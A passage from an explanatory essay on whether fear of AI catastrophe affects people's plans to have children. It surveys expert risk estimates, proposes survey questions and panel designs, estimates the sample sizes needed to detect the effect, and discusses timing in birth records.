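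Opinion could also harden quickly. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and compares AI with abortion, where American opinion moved sharply only after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. A serious accident might turn a weak belief held by a quarter of the public into a strong one within weeks, and estimates made during a calm period would not predict what followed.

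These are good reasons to distrust the low figures in the table, but they don't show that the high ones are right. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, and plenty of people would have a child at those odds. Experts also disagree. Axios quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as calling the outcome far less likely than a nuclear holocaust, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99.99 per cent. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". People who hear all this can easily conclude that nobody knows and go on with their plans.

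The older evidence probably applies to people who are merely worried, who are the great majority, but it provides very little information about people who are convinced.

### Questions and data that would test it

A useful survey would need to separate concern from expectation, extinction from unemployment, and plans from births. Six questions would do most of the work:

1. Do you plan to have a child, or another child, in the next three years? (Yes, no, or don't know.)
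2. How many children do you expect to have in all?
3. What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that AI will kill most people alive within 10 years? Within 30 years?
4. If AI did cause a catastrophe, would most people die quickly or live on in much worse conditions?
5. What is the chance that AI will cost you or your partner a job in the next five years?
6. If you learned for certain that AI would never cause a catastrophe, would your answer to the first question change?

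Interviewers should ask the questions about children first, because people who have just thought about extinction may adjust their answers to match. The last question fills the main gap in the polls on climate change and war. Interviewers should ask each partner all six questions separately, along with questions about religion, politics and general anxiety. The same survey could include an experiment in which respondents read about an imaginary couple, with the date and severity of the danger and the couple's job security varied at random. Respondents should be able to answer that the couple would have a child in every version, or in none.

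Researchers would need to ask the same people more than once. The German, Dutch and British panels already record births and interview their participants every year, so adding the third and fifth questions would cost little. The German survey already includes a list of worries each year. In other countries, researchers could add AI to the list of barriers in surveys such as the one in UNFPA's *New data show barriers to partnering and parenting* (2026), though this would show only the reasons people give.

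Such a study needs far more births to detect a small effect than a large one. If 10 per cent of childless people were strong believers, a panel would need about 180 first births to have a roughly 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of their first-birth rate. The Dutch panel recorded 262 and the German one 1,488. Detecting a 16 per cent reduction would take nearly 2,900 first births, and a 7 per cent reduction about 16,500. If a panel began asking in 2027, researchers could learn within a few years whether strong believers have largely stopped having children, but a small effect might go undetected for decades.

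National birth records can help with timing. A baby conceived in the week of Coxon's resignation is due around the start of June 2027, so published birth figures cannot yet reflect any reaction to it. If the September warnings led couples to wait, first births should dip that summer, most of all among women in their 20s, and then partly recover. A fall caused by lost work should build more slowly and be deepest among people in the occupations that AI affects most. AI could also lower births without anyone fearing it. An Institute for Family Studies article on AI and birth rates notes that many writers have linked the decline since 2007 to smartphones. AI companions could compete with relationships in a similar way.

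Staff at AI companies would be a good group to study because they have similar pay, education and job security, and they know the subject, but they disagree widely about the danger. If those who expect a catastrophe within ten years have children at the same rate as colleagues who don't, that would be strong evidence that the belief alone has little effect on whether people have children, at least among those who can afford to.
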